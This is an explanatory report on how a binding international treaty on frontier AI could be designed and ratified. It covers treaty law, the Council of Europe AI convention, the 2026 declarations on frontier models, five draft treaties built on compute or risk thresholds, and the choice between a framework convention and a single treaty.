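# A binding treaty on frontier AI: design, ratification and litigation

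## What makes a treaty binding, and does one cover frontier AI?

Under a binding treaty on frontier AI, states would take on duties in international law about the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models. No such treaty exists. States have signed one convention on AI, which concerns human rights, and in the autumn of 2026 groups of leaders endorsed two non-binding declarations on frontier models. Researchers have also written full drafts of an AI treaty. Evidence on how one would work in practice has to come from older agreements on tobacco, ozone, climate, mercury, disease and pollution damage. In these, states have already tried the provisions an AI treaty would need: thresholds for taking effect, regular reports, procedures for parties that fall short, and clauses that prompt governments to make it easier to sue companies.

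### From negotiation to national law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. It took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. Most of the rules apply to the United States anyway, because the drafters largely wrote down customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. The International Trade Centre makes this point in its guide to trade treaties, LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

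Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A "protocol", an "agreement" or a set of "regulations" can therefore be as binding as a "convention", while a declaration signed by presidents may not be binding. Lawyers look for an intention to create legal duties, and the wording is the main evidence of it. The word "shall" and a clause on ratification suggest that intention, while verbs such as "call for" and "welcome" are evidence against it.

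Delegates negotiate a text, often over several years, and then adopt it, which settles the wording but does not by itself bind any state. Under Article 9, adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote, unless the states choose another rule.

Governments then sign the treaty. A signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so, but in large multilateral treaties it normally means only that a government endorses the text and intends to seek approval at home. Even then, Article 18 requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Lawyers disagree about how much that rules out, but it falls well short of a duty to carry out the treaty. A state that had only signed an agreement requiring safety tests for AI models would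 not yet have to make anyone run them.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. People also use the word for domestic approval, when a parliament or other body approves the treaty under the national constitution. But the state commits itself to other states only when its government gives a formal document to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. The government can withhold that document even after parliament has approved the treaty. A state that did not sign in time can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect.

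A treaty may not yet bind a state that has ratified it. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's own terms determine when it enters into force, and negotiators of large treaties usually require a set number of ratifications. Until then, a state that has consented is a "contracting state" in the Convention's terms; it becomes a "party" once the treaty is in force for it. Article 26 then requires it to perform the treaty in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*, which the Convention's preamble describes as universally recognised. Under Article 27, a party may not use its national law to justify failing to perform.

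Two limits matter a great deal for AI. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, however many AI laboratories operate there. The parties are also states, so a company that trains a model ordinarily has no obligations under the treaty.

A treaty would bind AI developers through national law. Suppose the parties agreed that every model trained with more than a set amount of computation must undergo outside testing before release. Each government would then have to make the companies under its jurisdiction comply, by passing a statute, licensing large training runs or giving a regulator power to impose fines. In the United Kingdom, Parliament has to legislate before a treaty changes anyone's rights or duties at home. In the Netherlands, courts can apply some treaty provisions directly if the wording is precise enough, though a clause requiring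 governments to "take measures" would rarely qualify. A developer can therefore escape a treaty's rules if its government doesn't join, or joins and then fails to legislate. A state that joins can still gain some control over companies based elsewhere by regulating the models they sell on its market.

### Six treaties for comparison

Six agreements on health and the environment are useful comparisons because they contain many of the features that an AI treaty would need. The years given are when each agreement was adopted, and the numbers of parties are approximate.

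| Agreement | Subject | Year | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control | Tobacco use and the tobacco industry | 2003 | 180 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Preventing and responding to pandemics | 2025 | Not in force |
| International Health Regulations | Spread of disease across borders | 2005 | 195 |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | 1987 | 200 |
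| Paris Agreement | Climate change | 2015 | 195 |
| Minamata Convention | Mercury pollution | 2013 | 150 |

The International Health Regulations take effect without ratification. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopt them at their yearly assembly, and the regulations then bind every member that does not object by a deadline. The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement each build on an earlier framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed rules for later. The table also shows that nearly every state has accepted binding instruments on ozone, climate and disease, which suggests that such wide acceptance is possible for a technical subject. But wide membership shows only that states have consented, and their duties may still be weak or their performance poor.

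### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The nearest thing to a treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The convention took about five years to go from first study to signature. One committee began studying the idea in 2019, and a second took over in 2022 and drafted the text. Canada, Japan, the United States and the EU took part in the drafting alongside the member states. The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) records, and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September.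 Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists ten first-day signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the EU.

One of them, the EU, has ratified. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament backed the EU's membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and that the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, still had to give final approval. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

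That is not enough to bring the convention into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and then a waiting period of about three months. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force. Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states, either the 15 that have signed or others that sign later. The Council of Europe already lists the EU under "Parties", but in the Vienna Convention's terms the EU has only consented to a treaty that does not yet bind it. Seven years after the first committee met, the convention imposes no obligations beyond the limited duty that comes with signing.

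The convention covers the effects of AI on people's rights and on democratic institutions. Parties would have to ensure that AI systems comply with principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They would also have to ensure that people significantly affected by an AI system have enough information to challenge its decisions and a way to complain to an authority. Parties would have to require repeated assessments of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and allow their authorities to ban or suspend particular uses. A Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined, would review how they carry out these obligations.

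These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. In declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway said it would apply the obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU accepted the obligations and said it would carry them out through its AI Act, the regulation it passed in 2024, so the treaty reaches companies there only through domestic legislation. This flexibility helps governments with very different legal systems to sign, but it leaves companies with unequal duties from one party to the next.

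Governments also kept national defence out of the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes research and development too, unless testing an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This last exemption matters most for frontier AI. The convention would cover a chatbot built on a frontier model when a ministry used it to decide on benefits, but it would not cover the model's training or most laboratory work before release unless the testing exception applied. The drafters described the text as technology-neutral, and it contains no threshold of computing power or capability at which stricter rules begin. A party could use its power to suspend AI applications against a dangerous frontier system,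 but the convention would not oblige it to.

### Declarations on frontier models

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement on frontier AI models. In the full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders call on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

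Press counts of the signatories vary. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the European Commission, while DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported 22 states. Finland's published list has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted of those four.

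The Call is not a treaty under the Vienna Convention's tests. It has no clause on ratification or entry into force, and its verbs express wishes. Its first request uses the word "mandatory", but a government would still have to pass a law to make testing compulsory. The leaders did not set the capability thresholds they mention or ask anyone to halt or slow research. Stubb told Politico, in remarks that DCNews relayed, that he would personally prefer a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He said he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN's role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the proposal to explore an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

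A second declaration followed on 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, and all of them except France had already backed the September statement. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

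The company signatures are new, and the undertakings are more specific than those of September. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose the known risks of their models, open them to qualified outside evaluators and build in ways to shut them down. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository. Policymakers undertook to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty. This is the closest either declaration comes to addressing lawsuits, and it leaves open who would pay, under what standard of fault and in which courts.

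The declaration is not legally binding. Under the Vienna Convention's definition, only states can be parties to a treaty, so a company's signature is a public promise, which a court might at most take into account under national law. The French presidency's communiqué included neither a timetable nor sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked means of enforcement. The declaration may still serve as a first draft of treaty duties, since governments and developers have publicly accepted the same list.

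### The United States and China

The two countries that lead the competition in AI have stayed out of both declarations. President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He added that his government would encourage the technology and watch it closely. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under the previous administration and remains a signatory, but ratification looks remote given Trump's position.

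Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. When he met President Xi Jinping at the White House later in September, the two agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Bessent set out the wider plan in prepared remarks on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected a new bilateral dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He did not present it as a negotiation on limits to AI development.

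Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In one sentence, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding as covering "any military decisions"; in another, he described it as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the narrower version, armed forces could use AI to choose individual targets without a person approving each one. According to VOA, neither government included the agreement in any written statement after the talks, so there is no text to settle which version applies.

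The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, so it does not apply to an unwritten understanding like this one. Article 3 preserves any legal force an oral agreement may have under other rules, but Bessent described a political understanding, and nothing in his account suggests that either president meant to create a legal duty. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, not the training of frontier models.

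At the same summit Trump repeated that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. But Trump's objection is to international control, and he has still accepted a bilateral alert channel. An agreement that began with the two governments exchanging warnings and test methods would fit that position better than a new UN agency, although neither government has offered to go from exchanging information to accepting binding limits. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

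## What would an AI treaty require states to do?

The fullest drafts of a treaty on frontier AI come from researchers and campaigners, and they differ on states' basic duty. Some would require states to stop anyone from training larger models. Others would let training continue under outside inspection and require states to halt it only if tests reveal a serious danger.

### Five proposals

The strictest drafts aim to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. One of them, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*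 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a closely related draft with many of the same articles.

Both texts measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a chip performs. States would have to ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. They would also have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, while smaller runs would need no approval. The 10²⁴ limit is below the frontier. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025, which people could continue to use.

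Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to bring every sizeable cluster of AI chips into declared facilities open to inspectors, so that developers could not evade limits on training by assembling chips in secret. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would also have to monitor or ban research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, including work on AI methods other than machine learning.

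The two drafts differ on who makes decisions. The book's draft creates an agency with a 15-member executive council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most decisions need a simple majority. Scher and colleagues start with a council of two, the United States and China, which can act only by consensus. In both drafts, the agency's head can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. With a two-member council, either government could let the change lapse by withholding approval. Washington seems more likely to discuss the smaller council, given President Trump's preference for dealing directly with Beijing, but every other state would be accepting rules that two governments control.

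Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty without a fixed ban. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit to tests of the model and audits of their security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China joined.

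Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, attach the duties to the risk that a system poses. They suggest a broad convention with a separate protocol on AI safety. The protocol sorts systems into four tiers:

- **Negligible risk:** states need not coordinate any restrictions.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence that meets common standards.
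- **Tolerable risk:** only an international joint laboratory may build and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may build it until better safety methods exist.

A political council would set the boundaries between tiers, and a scientific commission would assess where each type of system belongs.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has written a treaty that would ban developing AI above an agreed amount of computation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and talks on an agency to enforce the treaty. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in the two later drafts. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country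 has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

| Proposal | States bound | Trigger | Main duties | Deciding body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | All parties | New training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of older models above 10²³ | Ban those runs; report runs above 10²² in advance; declare chip clusters; restrict research | Council of 15 states, mostly by majority |
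| Scher and colleagues | All parties, led by the United States and China | The same figures | The same, plus US and Chinese approval for each run above 10²² | Council of the United States and China, by consensus |
| Scholefield and colleagues | All parties, including the United States and China | A compute threshold still to be set | Require audits; pause development if the risk is unacceptable | Network of AI safety institutes |
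| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Parties to the safety protocol, at first a core group | Assessed risk of the system | License, move to a joint laboratory or prohibit, depending on risk | Political council with scientific advice |
| Miotti's 2023 text | All parties | An agreed compute threshold, reportedly 10²¹ FLOP | Ban development above it; prepare for emergencies; negotiate an agency | Regular meeting of the parties |

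### Results, steps and procedures

All five proposals place their duties on states. A treaty can word such a duty in several ways, and the wording determines what counts as a breach.

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome, by whatever means it chooses. Under Article IV of the book's draft, each party must not permit anyone in its jurisdiction to carry out a training run above the limits. A government that passed a strict law and hired good inspectors would still breach the treaty if a company completed a banned run without the government's knowledge.

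An obligation of conduct requires a state to take specified steps, even if they do not fully succeed. Article IX of the same draft requires each party to set up or empower a domestic agency that penalises banned research, and to pass any laws the agency needs. A state would meet that duty by creating a working agency with real powers. If a researcher then evaded the agency, the state would not have broken Article IX, but it might have broken its separate duty under Article VIII to prevent such research.

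A procedural obligation requires a state to follow a set process, such as giving notice or seeking approval. One example is the draft's duty to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts. A state that let a run go ahead unreported would breach this duty even if the run was harmless. If the state had properly reported the run, it would not be in breach even if the run later proved dangerous.

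Procedural breaches are the easiest to prove, because it is simple to check whether a report arrived on time. Results matter most for safety, but a government may hesitate to guarantee what every company on its territory will do. The draft treaty seems to account for this. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor small chip sales, where no authority could expect to catch every buyer, but it requires states to achieve the result for large training runs, which need thousands of chips.

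### One training run under each proposal

Suppose a Canadian company plans to train a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about what Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released in 2025. On their assumptions about chip speed, the training would take about two months on 1,000 H100 chips.

Under the book's draft, Canada would have to forbid the run, which is five times the limit. If officials discovered it halfway through, they would have to halt it and report it to the agency. The council may approve larger runs by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles, but a general-purpose model would be a poor candidate. Scher and colleagues' version would also require Canada to forbid the run, but there the technical body grants exemptions, and either the United States or China can veto them.

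Whether the conditional treaty would cover the run depends on the threshold, which Scholefield and colleagues leave to the safety institutes. The run would be covered at a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP but not at 10²⁵. If it were covered, Canada would have to require tests during training, audits of the company's security and management, and reports from the cloud provider on how much computing power the company used. The company could finish the run unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Canada's own institute would probably do the most sensitive tests, since governments may not give foreign evaluators such deep access to a model, and other countries would have to accept its findings. A government keen to protect its leading AI company would then have influence over tests that could stop the company's training run.

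Under the framework convention, Canada's duties would also depend on more than the size of the run, because they would vary with the planned model's risk tier. If the commission judged the risk manageable, Canada would have to make sure the company held a licence, which could require outside safety tests and strong protection against theft of the model. If the commission judged the risk higher but tolerable, Canada would have to stop the company and leave any such project to the joint laboratory. In the top tier, even the laboratory could not proceed.

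Miotti's 2023 text would require Canada to forbid the training run, which is 5,000 times the reported threshold. A ban on superintelligence without a numerical threshold would leave Canada to judge whether a model of this size was close enough to superintelligence to be covered.

The two strict drafts would treat a run a tenth as large, at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, very differently. Both would allow it only with prior approval. Under the book's draft, Canada would send the agency the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give its staff supervised access to the data. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the run could begin, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, US and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, so China could stop the Canadian project simply by not responding.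 The company could also use only techniques on an approved list.

### Computation as a trigger

Drafters favour computation as the measure because they can calculate it before a model exists. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which a few firms make and governments can trace. A numerical threshold is also less open to dispute than a phrase such as "dangerous AI". Scher and colleagues compare such a threshold to the one in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

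The comparison has a weakness. A kiloton is the same amount of explosive energy every year, while a FLOP buys more capability as algorithms improve. Citing research on language models, Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If *C* is the amount needed today, the amount needed after *t* years is

*C* ÷ 3ᵗ

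A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today is at the threshold where the ban begins. Developers could match it with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, and with 10²² FLOP, where reporting begins, after a little over four. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, just small enough that it need not be declared, could do that much computation in about a week. After the same four years or so, a developer who stayed within the 10²⁴ limit could build a model that would take 10²⁶ FLOP today.

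Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects models to keep improving under a computation limit, even one below what developers commonly use.

The treaty could lower the limit as algorithms improve. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives an international agency that power, and the limits it agrees with member states would have legal force in each of them. But repeated cuts would eventually bring ordinary computers under the treaty. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead restrict research, to slow that improvement in algorithms. They concede that restricting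 research is normally a bad idea. It is also the most intrusive duty in their agreement, because a state would have to control what its scientists study and publish, as well as what its companies build.

There is also disagreement over which computation to count. A developer can improve a model by training it further after the main run, or by letting it use more computation for each answer. The two strict drafts count further training but not the computation used to run a finished model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that newer models gain ability from using more computation to answer, which weakens the link between the size of a training run and what the model can do.

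Proposals also disagree on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds in international proposals from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. National and EU rules tend to start higher. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes a rough convergence around 10²⁶ FLOP in South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress. These thresholds mainly identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, whereas the two strict drafts would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ figure. Governments may therefore agree fairly easily to use computation as the unit but find it very hard to agree on where a prohibition should begin.

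### Capability as a trigger

A capability trigger would apply when a model could do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, regardless of how much computation went into the model. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training on this basis, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

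Article II of their draft, which also appears in the book's draft, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so states must presume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Although the ban is written in terms of capability, it therefore applies according to the number of FLOP used in training.

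Less extreme capabilities are easier to test for, though the tests remain unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a question's wording can greatly affect a model's score, and that evaluators cannot foresee every dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI assistance could do the work.

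A treaty could avoid some of this uncertainty by making developers prove that a model is safe. Miotti and Akash Wasil have argued for this because it is common practice in other high-risk industries. Ideally, they would require developers to show how a system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this yet. A treaty that set that standard today would amount to a ban.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues rely most heavily on judgements of capability and risk, and they admit that the methods are in their infancy. When scientists disagree, they propose that regulators use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. They point to nuclear power, where the accepted chance of severe damage to a reactor core is typically below one in 10,000 a year. But engineers have decades of experience with reactors, and AI systems that do not yet exist have no comparable record. Governments and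 companies are still discussing what to prohibit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a closed meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries. They tried to identify risks that nobody should permit, and discussed how to define and enforce "red lines" against them.

Combining the two triggers seems more workable than relying on either. Developers who use more than a set amount of computation could be required to report their plans and submit to tests, and the results could determine whether they may continue. South Korea already considers capability and social impact alongside computation, and the conditional treaty takes a similar approach. The combination would still miss a dangerous model trained with little computation. It would also not satisfy those who want a ban, because testing during or after training may come too late.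 Scher and colleagues argue that states must stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, since they would otherwise have to control every copy and use of it.

### Lost benefits and existing leads

A low limit on training would also block models that might speed up medical research or raise living standards. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that people could keep using existing models, that specialised systems could qualify for exemptions, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would outweigh these benefits. They note that regulators act against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

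That reply depends on the 10 per cent estimate. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many experts gave figures around that level, but these are judgements about an unprecedented event. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or expects better safety methods within a few years, has less reason to accept a halt that Scher and colleagues say might last decades. Finke notes that most proposals to limit AI development treat the limits as temporary, partly because of the benefits lost while they last. He imagines states raising the computation limit in stages as they meet agreed conditions.

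The more permissive proposals depend less on any one estimate of the danger. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would weigh a system's benefits against its risks and let the joint laboratory develop some systems that are too risky for private companies. They also suggest separate protocols to share access and income with poorer countries. Scholefield and colleagues would stop only projects that the institutes judged unacceptable and would not exempt an international laboratory.

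The other objection is that the two strict drafts would disadvantage countries that are behind. States whose companies trained large models before the treaty would keep them, while latecomers could not train their own. Latecomers could download many of those models for free, but the limit on further training would prevent them from changing the models substantially. The council's two members would have political control as well as this technical advantage. Scher and colleagues answer that the council can expand, and that states joining the treaty could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Latecomers would then share the benefits but would not have an equal say over the rules.

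The United States could object that it would lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. China would soon catch up if the United States stopped alone, and even if both stopped, the United States would give up the chance to move further ahead. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so winning the race would protect no one. That argument gives both governments a reason to ban systems they believe they could not control, but less reason to accept a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would also stop companies from training new versions of models they already sell.

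## Should there be one detailed treaty, a framework with protocols, or a non-binding text?

Most of the treaty drafts put every rule into one document. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would instead start with a broad convention and add protocols. The leaders behind the two declarations of 2026 settled for texts with no legal force. The form of an agreement affects how soon states have precise duties and how easily they can change those duties as the technology develops.

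### The case for a single detailed treaty

In a detailed treaty, states agree on the rules and how to check compliance before anyone ratifies. A government cannot accept the general aims and refuse the precise duties, because both are in the same text. Villalobos and Maas note in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that treaties on weapons of mass destruction usually take this form and tend to be more robust. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, itself requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. A ban on large training runs would need similar precision, since it would have no effect until states agreed on a numerical threshold.

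Such treaties take a long time to write. Baker (2024) points out in *International law and advanced AI* that more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He expects a small group of states to reach agreement faster than the whole world could. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an accord on chemical weapons and promised to work for a global ban, which states adopted three years later. But a small group would have less legitimacy, because an accident with an advanced model could harm people in countries that had no say in the rules.

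Governments also find it hard to amend a large treaty once it is in force. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single specific text could lock in the international rules on AI for decades. A mistake about which computation to count would then be very hard to correct.

### From framework convention to protocol

A framework convention sets broad duties and leaves the detailed rules to later protocols. The broad duties are binding from the start, even if they are vague, but a state can join the convention without joining any protocol.

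The ozone treaties are the best argument for starting with a framework and adding protocols. In March 1985 governments could not agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. They instead adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which required "appropriate measures" and cooperation on research, and called for a protocol by 1987 if possible. Two months later British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for cuts in CFCs and took effect in January 1989.

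The tobacco protocol took much longer. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control of 2003 dealt with smuggling in fairly general terms. Its parties began negotiating a protocol on illicit trade in 2008 and adopted it in 2012. The protocol requires states to license manufacturers and track packets through the supply chain. It came into force in 2018 and has roughly 70 parties, compared with 180 for the convention, so most of the convention's parties are bound only by its general duty on smuggling.

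Governments adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto set binding emission limits for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Governments tried a different approach in the Paris Agreement of 2015.

The table gives the time from each convention's adoption until its later agreement took effect. It includes the biodiversity convention, whose two protocols Villalobos and Maas cite as further examples of delay.

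| Framework convention | Later agreement | Adopted | In force | Total wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 1989 | 4 |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Cartagena Protocol, on modified organisms | 2000 | 2003 | 11 |
| Climate, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol | 1997 | 2005 | 13 |
| Tobacco, 2003 | Protocol on illicit trade | 2012 | 2018 | 15 |
| Biodiversity, 1992 | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | 2010 | 2014 | 22 |
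| Climate, 1992 | Paris Agreement | 2015 | 2016 | 24 |

Ozone is the exception, and its negotiators had unusual advantages. A few companies made most CFCs, substitutes were feasible, and satellites could measure the damage. Frontier AI also depends on a few companies, but they have no harmless substitute to sell, and experts disagree about how large the danger is.

A framework can also fail to produce a protocol. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework with separate protocols on different weapons, and its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026, and nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the parties decide by consensus. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026),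 the meeting extended the talks by two years, during which countries may propose binding or non-binding rules.

### How the Paris Agreement mixes the two

The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty that lets each state choose its own target. Under Article 4, every party must prepare a national plan for cutting emissions, submit it to the secretariat and submit a new one every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan. These are binding obligations of procedure and conduct. A party has no obligation to achieve its plan, and other parties cannot dictate how ambitious the plan should be.

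On the last day of the Paris climate talks, American officials found that the text said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts. They had the word changed to "should", because a binding target might have forced President Obama to ask a hostile Senate for approval.

An AI treaty on this model could require each state to publish its rules for frontier developers, including its chosen compute threshold, and update them every year. Governments that distrust international control could join while giving up little of their own. Canada might set its threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP while another party chose 10²⁷.

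That freedom does more damage with AI than with climate. Emissions add up, so a country with a weak target worsens the global result only in proportion to its share of emissions. But a single dangerous model, trained lawfully in the most permissive country, could hurt people everywhere. The Paris method looks better suited to national plans and incident reports than to limits on training.

### When a framework would suit AI

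Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most workable option for AI, mainly because the leading powers are split. They foresee two rival treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, on terms that protect their technical lead. China might then gather Global South countries around a treaty with stricter rules on risk and strong duties to share the benefits. Both groups could probably accept a convention with vague commitments on safety and sharing, and would at least negotiate the details in one place.

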